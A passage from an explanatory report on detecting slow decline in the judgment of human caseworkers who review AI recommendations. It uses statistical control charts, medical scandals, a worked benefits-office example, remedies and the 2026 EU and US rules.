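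Some monitoring systems use moving baselines. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how an English hospital regulator could compare each hospital with its own past and keep updating that baseline with recent data. This is a sensible way to look for sudden breaks. The paper also recommends comparing each hospital with the others, which could reveal one that had slipped slowly while the rest had not. An office whose branches all adopted AI at the same time can't rely on comparing them with each other.

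Comparing an institution only with its own record can also hide problems if it started badly. *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates* (Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues, 2004) applied seven tests to all 371 heart transplants at St George's Hospital in London, where 21% of patients had died within 30 days. Two tests that compared cumulative results with a fixed benchmark of 15% signalled a problem by the 57th operation. A chart that compared the programme with its own record showed only an improvement early on, because so many of the first patients had died that later results looked normal. The 15% benchmark was itself debatable, because the researchers had no national average for the period and had to choose a figure.

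The baseline also has to be accurate. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a hospital trust that happened to have only 23 MRSA infections in the year that became its baseline, after 37 the year before. In the next three years it had 40, 41 and 38, and missed its target each time. In the office example, if the true error rate has always been 13% but an unlucky sample put the baseline at 12%, the chart will give a false alarm about every four years instead of every 20. A baseline of 1,200 cases has a margin of error of nearly 2 points, so several thousand cases would be better, as with the before-and-after comparisons.

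Sometimes a new baseline is unavoidable, for instance after a change in the law. The office should then record the reason and continue the old chart for case types that the change did not affect.

### Watching ten charts, or a hundred

An office can easily tolerate one false alarm in 20 years from a single chart. If it charts ten independent indicators with the same settings, it should expect a false alarm about every two years. With a hundred charts, such as one for each caseworker, it should expect about five a year. If two of the hundred indicators actually get worse in a given year and the charts detect both, about five of that year's seven alarms will be false.

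The office can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. Each extra 2.3 points makes them about ten times rarer and adds only about 330 cases to the wait before a real decline is detected.

| Number of charts | Threshold for one false alarm in 20 years overall | Average wait to detect a sudden rise to 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 6 months |
| 10 | 7.3 | 9 months |
| 100 | 9.6 | 12 to 13 months |

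This assumes 100 cases a month on every chart. That is realistic for indicators that the computer already logs, but blind re-decisions for a hundred caseworkers would mean re-deciding 10,000 cases a month. If the office re-decides only 5 cases a month for each person, detecting a rise takes almost ten years, even with the original threshold of 5. Blind re-decisions can reasonably support one chart for the whole office and perhaps a few for large teams, but not one for each caseworker.

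Regulators who watch many charts usually accept some false alarms and try to limit the share of alerts that are false. The system that Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe could scan about 200,000 CUSUM charts of hospital deaths at once. With a very strict threshold, it produced about 30 alerts a quarter. Staff first checked each alert for errors in the records and differences between patients. In the year to July 2008 they took up 42 of 85 alerts with the hospitals, and in 2009–2010 about 30% of alerts led to a hospital improvement plan.

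Mid Staffordshire was one of the hospitals that set off alerts. Its deaths after strokes were in line with expectations until the summer of 2007, when the charts signalled. The trust repeatedly blamed the way it had coded its records. An investigation that began in March 2008 found sustained excess deaths, particularly among emergency patients, and many organisational failures.

Choosing a test after seeing the results is a less obvious way of running too many tests. St George's suspended transplants in 2000 amid reports that eight of the last ten patients had died. Poloniecki and colleagues calculated that the chance of a false alarm over the whole series ranged from 0.2% to 28% across their seven tests, but they warned that nobody can calculate it when people pick a test because the results already look bad. The same problem applies when someone uses a chart to claim that an office's decisions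 have declined, so it is reasonable to ask when they chose the indicator, the starting date and the threshold.

### Bristol and Harold Shipman

Two British medical scandals show the kind of problem such charts might help detect when no single event stands out. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies died after heart surgery. Harold Shipman, a general practitioner near Manchester, murdered more than 200 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. Neither case was a slow loss of judgment, but in both the individual deaths could pass for ordinary ones, because babies with heart defects sometimes die in surgery and most of Shipman's victims were elderly.

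Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, asked when a chart would have raised the alarm. They used a close relative of the CUSUM that also adds up evidence case by case. Their Bristol data covered operations on children under one year old from 1984 to 1995. The chart could have signalled after the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register, a national record of heart operations, was published. The date depended on when an expected death rate was published, as well as on results in Bristol, because the chart needed that rate for comparison.

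Charts of patient deaths would have flagged Shipman in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data and the comparison. Woodall reproduces two of them. One compares deaths of his patients over 64 at home or in the practice with those of local doctors' patients, and looks for a doubling of the odds of death. The other compares his older patients with those of doctors throughout England and Wales. The earlier date seems to come from the narrower measure, which makes sense because he killed people at home or in the practice. Including many unrelated deaths dilutes the signal, just as averaging over all cases dilutes a decline that affects only hard ones.

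The 1985 date is hypothetical. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) explains that nobody had data on the death rates of individual GPs. It also mentions that a patient Shipman killed in January 1986 was his 65th victim. Even with perfect data, the chart would have come too late for more than 60 people.

Looking at one year at a time would have been worse, as later figures show. According to Plus' *Could maths have caught Shipman?*, about 10 more of his patients died each year than expected in the early 1990s, 1.7 standard deviations above normal. No single year at that level would cross a three-sigma limit. A CUSUM with the settings the hospital regulator later used would add 1.4 each year and pass a threshold of 5 in the fourth year. By 1998 there were nearly 40 excess deaths a year, or 6.6 standard deviations, and any chart would have caught him.

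Researchers at Imperial College London then tested whether routine monitoring was feasible. They charted patient deaths for 1,009 GPs from 1993 to 1999, and 12 GPs set off the alarm, including Shipman. His alarm came about 18 months before anyone raised concerns, according to evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into the deaths of babies at an English hospital. The other 11 GPs had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. At the same rate of alarms, monitoring all 27,000 GPs in England and Wales would have produced more than 300, nearly all of them about innocent doctors. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using such charts as a screening tool that leads to careful investigation.

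These analysts all knew whom they were looking for, which made their task easier. *Routine mortality monitoring for detecting mass murder in UK general practice* tested the method on simulated practices that resembled real ones in Scotland. The simulation covered only three years, because practices changed too much for longer monitoring. CUSUM charts were the most sensitive of those tested, but they reliably caught more than half of the problem practices only when there were 10 excess deaths a year, and the false alarm rate was above 15%. High staff turnover also limits how long an office can be usefully monitored. A team chart that needs 18 months to detect a gradual decline won't reveal much about the original staff if half of them have left by then.

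## Finding the cause of a warning and acting on it

An alarm on a chart shows that something has probably changed, but not what. In an invented example, 100 caseworkers at a benefits office decide 100,000 applications a year using an AI's recommendations. Two years after the AI's launch, the office's indicators look like this.

| Indicator | At launch | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that are right | 92% | 93% |
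| Error-catch rate | 30% | 20% |
| Accuracy without the AI | 88% | 80% |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Appeals per 100 refusals | 8.5 | 6.5 |

A director who saw only final accuracy, overrides and appeals would be pleased. The other two figures suggest that the caseworkers are getting worse.

Before looking for causes, the office should find out whether its reviewers still improve the decisions. The cheapest way is to have colleagues re-decide 200 overrides from each period blind. For yes-or-no decisions,

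human value added = override rate × (2 × override precision − 1)

Suppose 75% of the overrides were right at launch and only 25% are right now. In every 10,000 cases, caseworkers used to correct 300 of the AI's errors and overturn 100 of its right answers, and now they correct 100 errors and overturn 300 right answers. Human value added has therefore fallen from +2 percentage points to −2, with a margin of error of about half a point for each figure. The AI alone would have been right in 90% of cases at launch and 95% now, so final accuracy rose only because the AI improved, and the caseworkers' overrides reduced that gain.

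### Working through the explanations

Dates rule out many explanations for a warning, so the office needs a dated log of everything that might affect its decisions, such as software updates, new forms and staff cuts. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance from the US regulator of national banks, recommended such a log for lending and noted that many banks didn't keep one.

**Case mix.** Harder applications would lower both the catch rate and the unassisted scores. The same guidance describes reports that compare the scores and characteristics of current applicants with those of the people whose data was used to build a credit model. A benefits office can compare this year's applicants with those at launch in the same way. It can also check scores on the repeated cases in its AI-free tests. In this office, those scores have fallen as much as scores on new cases, so case mix isn't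 the main cause.

**Staff turnover.** Turnover explains only part of the fall from 88% to 80%. Thirty of the 100 caseworkers joined after the launch, and they now score 75% without the AI. The 70 long-serving caseworkers score 82%, down from 88% at launch. If turnover were the only cause, the long-serving caseworkers would still score 88%, and the newcomers would have to score 61% to bring the average down to 80%.

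**Changed rules.** In month 10 a new law raised the income limit for the benefit. To see whether this matters, the office sorts its overrides by reason. The OCC guidance distinguished overrides that follow a special policy, those based on information the model lacks, and those based on "gut feeling", and it called for banks to measure how each kind turned out. In 160 of every 300 wrong overrides, caseworkers had applied the old income limit. The AI's developers had updated the limit, but many caseworkers had not noticed the change. On types of cases the new law doesn't affect, the long-serving staff's unassisted score still fell from 88% to 83%. With about 1,000 such test decisions in each period, the margin of error on that drop is about 3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

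The fall in appeals has a different cause. It began the month the office moved its appeal form online, and it was steepest among people who had applied on paper. Some of them have probably given up on appealing. The office can confirm this by re-deciding a sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

The office installed a **new AI version** in month 14. This explains why final accuracy rose, but it can't directly explain why people do worse with the AI hidden. It could explain the lower catch rate if the errors that remain are subtler. The office can test this by planting the first year's seeded errors again, among caseworkers who haven't seen them. A catch rate close to 30% would mean that the errors had changed rather than the reviewers, but the office finds 21%.

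**Workload.** After staff cuts, each caseworker decides five applications a day instead of four. Reviewers in this office catch about 20% of seeded errors in both quiet and busy weeks, which suggests that workload isn't the main cause. If it were, they might catch 30% in quiet weeks and 15% in busy ones. This evidence isn't conclusive, since quiet weeks may fall in holiday periods, when different people apply. A better test would be to give a randomly chosen group of caseworkers four applications a day for a few months.

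**Weaker judgment.** If judgment has weakened, the same people should do worse on equally difficult cases, whether the AI is hidden or visible, and the decline should usually be gradual. Ruling out the other causes is not enough to show this. The invented office fits the pattern, but that doesn't show that the AI weakened people's judgment, because a smaller training budget could have had the same effect. If unassisted scores also fell by 5 points in a similar office without AI, the invented office should look for another cause.

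There are therefore several causes, and they call for different action. A reminder about the income limit could prevent 160 wrong decisions in every 10,000, which would raise final accuracy from 93% to 94.6%. Bringing back the paper appeal form would also be cheap, but neither step would improve the weaker judgment.

### How monitoring itself fails

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this applies to measures of how carefully people review an AI's work.

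A number can become a target without anyone officially setting it. In an undated exchange on BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, a reader had heard that examiners look for discrimination when a lender overrides more than 10% of its credit scores. Someone replied that this was "the word on the street", although it wasn't in the written procedures and could change at any time. The exchange doesn't show that any lender held back overrides to stay under 10%, but a lender that believed the rumor would have a reason to.

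There is better evidence that the definition of an override can make the override rate look too low. According to the OCC, some banks sent applicants with scores in a middle band, such as 190 to 210, to an analyst and then left them out of the override count. Suppose 200 applicants score below 190 and 20 of them get a loan, while another 200 score within the band and 80 of them do. If the bank leaves out the applicants in the band, its override rate is 10%. If it uses 210 as the cut-off, as the regulator recommended, the rate is 25%. A bank may have good reasons for looking harder at borderline applicants, but it shouldn't be able to lower its override rate by widening the band. An office should write down its definitions before launch and keep calculating the old version of any indicator it changes.

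Seeded errors can stop working when missing one has consequences for the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a move to other work or retraining. That may help a tired reviewer, but it also gives colleagues a reason to warn one another about seeded errors. If the catch rate for seeded errors climbs from 20% to 45% while the rate for natural errors stays at 20%, staff have probably learned to spot the seeded ones.

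The manager who promised savings from the AI should not also run the measurements. Even an honest manager can produce a flattering result by approving slightly easier test cases or deciding that a bad quarter was unrepresentative. The US veterans' appeals board had a similar conflict of interest when it reported its own accuracy to Congress. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US bank regulators issued jointly in April 2026, calls for "effective challenge" of models by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get things changed. It also rightly says that the quality of a review depends on its rigour more than on the organisation chart. An independent unit that doesn't understand benefits law would be useless. But outsiders can check who reports to whom much more easily than they can check rigour.

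Monitoring can also make staff defensive. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking review times and overrides is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data in appraisals. A caseworker who expects a reprimand for every missed error might refer all doubtful cases to a supervisor, or spend time writing notes to protect themselves instead of examining the evidence. How often this happens is unclear. But a year of results is too imprecise to judge one person by, so the office loses little by keeping names from managers.

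### Who should hold the data

A person who checks recommendations one at a time can't see a trend. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate this real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which someone follows patterns across many cases and can have the AI retrained or the work reorganised. They add a third kind of oversight to enforce legal and contractual duties. When they applied their template to a hiring system, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. Every indicator should therefore have one named person responsible for it.

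In the benefits office, the owner could be an audit unit that reports to the head of the agency rather than to the operations manager. It would hold the raw records, the test answers and the list of seeded errors. Caseworkers would see their own results privately, and the operations manager would see results by team. The agency's board and an outside body, such as an ombudsman, should get the complete series, including indicators that someone has proposed to drop. The AI's supplier needs to know which recommendations were wrong. Staff representatives should know what data the office collects and how it has promised not to use that data.

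The office should also decide in advance who hears about an alarm and how quickly. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, an internal adviser's warning never reached the file of the meeting that discussed it. A rule that the board receives every alarm within a week, with or without an explanation, would make a similar failure less likely.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues list many possible remedies, but most are proposals, and the evidence that they fix slow decline is mostly indirect.

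Regular work without the AI may not be enough to make up for lost practice. The Polish doctors whose detection rate fell were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, so if the AI caused the fall, frequent unassisted work didn't prevent it. Unassisted work can also harm the people whose cases it involves. If the benefits office decided a tenth of its applications without AI, at 80% accuracy instead of 93%, it would make about 1,300 more wrong decisions a year. Practice on closed cases avoids this harm and takes only staff time.

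Recording a judgment before seeing the recommendation keeps people from anchoring on the AI's answer and gives auditors a record they can use. The method suits an office where reviewers accept nearly everything. It could be the wrong choice for this office, because its caseworkers already reject too many right recommendations and committing to an answer first could make that worse. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

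Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. It might relieve boredom, but nobody seems to have shown that it preserves judgment over years. It can also leave an office with fewer people who know any one benefit thoroughly.

Some evidence for smaller caseloads comes from the Chinese lender, whose loan officers added less value in their busiest hours. But the workload wasn't assigned at random, so other features of those hours may have mattered. Returning the benefits office to four applications a day would mean hiring 25 people.

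Another approach is to give reviewers less to check and motivate them to check it well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. Many participants checked every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating, probably because they had only 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades. They also wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI had decided, and contact with other reviewers. The groups then designed interfaces on paper, but the workshops did not test whether these would help reviewers catch more errors.

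Newcomers need protected training cases, which they decide alone before seeing the correct answer and the AI's recommendation. The school experiment in which a guided tutor did not harm exam results gives some reason for optimism, but it is weak evidence about caseworkers. The feedback is probably the important part, since practice without it can reinforce mistakes.

With evidence this weak, the office should treat every remedy as an experiment and judge it by the indicators that triggered the warning. It needs a comparison group, or regression to the mean could make a useless remedy look effective. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several remedies together, which would normally make it impossible to tell which one worked. The office can separate the effects of two remedies by assigning them independently. A random half of the caseworkers practise on closed cases, and a separately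 drawn random half get smaller caseloads, so about a quarter get both and a quarter get neither. Detecting a rise in the catch rate from 20% to 30% takes about 290 seeded errors in each half, or somewhat more because the same person handles several of them. The office should also set an end date, after which it stops any remedy that has shown no benefit.

### The case for ending the review

The office might do better to give up on most of these remedies. Even if they made the caseworkers as good at reviewing as they were at launch, the caseworkers would correct 150 of today's AI's errors in every 10,000 cases and overturn about 106 of its right answers. Final decisions would be 0.44 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, which is 440 more right decisions a year. If each review takes 20 minutes, that is about 75 hours for every extra right decision. Applicants would probably benefit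 more if the office spent those hours on appeals or on helping people who struggle with the form.

A review that adds nothing is also misleading, because applicants think somebody has considered their case and the caseworker takes the blame for decisions the AI in effect made. Practising a skill only to keep this arrangement going is hard to justify.

The calculation counts all errors equally, although wrongly stopping a disabled person's income is worse than a small overpayment. It also assumes that the next version of the AI will be at least as good, and somebody has to be able to check that.

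A reasonable compromise is for the office to automate the types of case in which reviewers add nothing, and to tell applicants that it does so. Perhaps ten of the 100 caseworkers would then become a specialist team that decides appeals and difficult cases from scratch and re-decides a random sample of the automated ones. They would keep their skill by using it every day. They would also need the power to correct an error for everyone it affected, a power nobody exercised during Robodebt even after hundreds of tribunal rulings. The office would still track the AI's accuracy, the correction rate and the specialists' unassisted performance, but it could stop measuring how well the other 90 review recommendations.

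If an office cannot name someone who can correct a decision, it should not automate that decision, however accurate the AI is. The law may also require human oversight.

### What the rules require in late 2026

Neither the EU AI Act nor current US guidance on bank models explicitly requires an organisation to measure whether its reviewers are getting worse.

The EU AI Act's main duties of human oversight don't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits and assessing creditworthiness. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those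 intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Organisations that use a high-risk system will then have to assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", in the wording reproduced by activeMind.legal. They will also have to monitor how the system operates, though that duty doesn't cover the people overseeing it. A regulator could still argue that reviewers who have stopped catching errors are no longer competent overseers, and a falling catch rate would be important evidence for that.

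The Act mentions automation bias, but mainly requires providers, the companies that supply the systems, to make overseers aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this is difficult to enforce and neglects the design and context that cause the bias. Organisations already have a separate duty concerning their staff's knowledge of AI, but the July regulation weakened it. They must now take measures to support AI literacy, when previously they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.

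The Act will also require public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights, according to VDE, a German technology association. Some banks and insurers will have to do the same. The assessment comes before first use, so it could be a good time to record a baseline, but it doesn't oblige anyone to repeat the tests two years later.

American bank regulators used to come closer to requiring the right data. In its 1997 guidance, the OCC expected banks to report overrides by reason and monitor how they performed, mainly because too many overrides would defeat the purpose of a credit score. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the withdrawal of that guidance on 17 April 2026. The joint guidance that took effect that day doesn't mention overrides. In it, regulators ask banks to monitor whether their models still perform as expected. It excludes generative and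 agentic AI and is not enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. Another bank regulator, the FDIC (2024), tells examiners in its manual to expect managers to review the performance of overrides, but the manual predates the new guidance.

An organisation can therefore comply with the rules and still lack the records needed to detect a slow decline. Under the AI Act, for example, it must keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. If the invented benefits office had deleted its logs after six months, it could not have compared its current overrides with those at launch. It would have to plan from the start to keep them longer, removing names where data protection law requires it.
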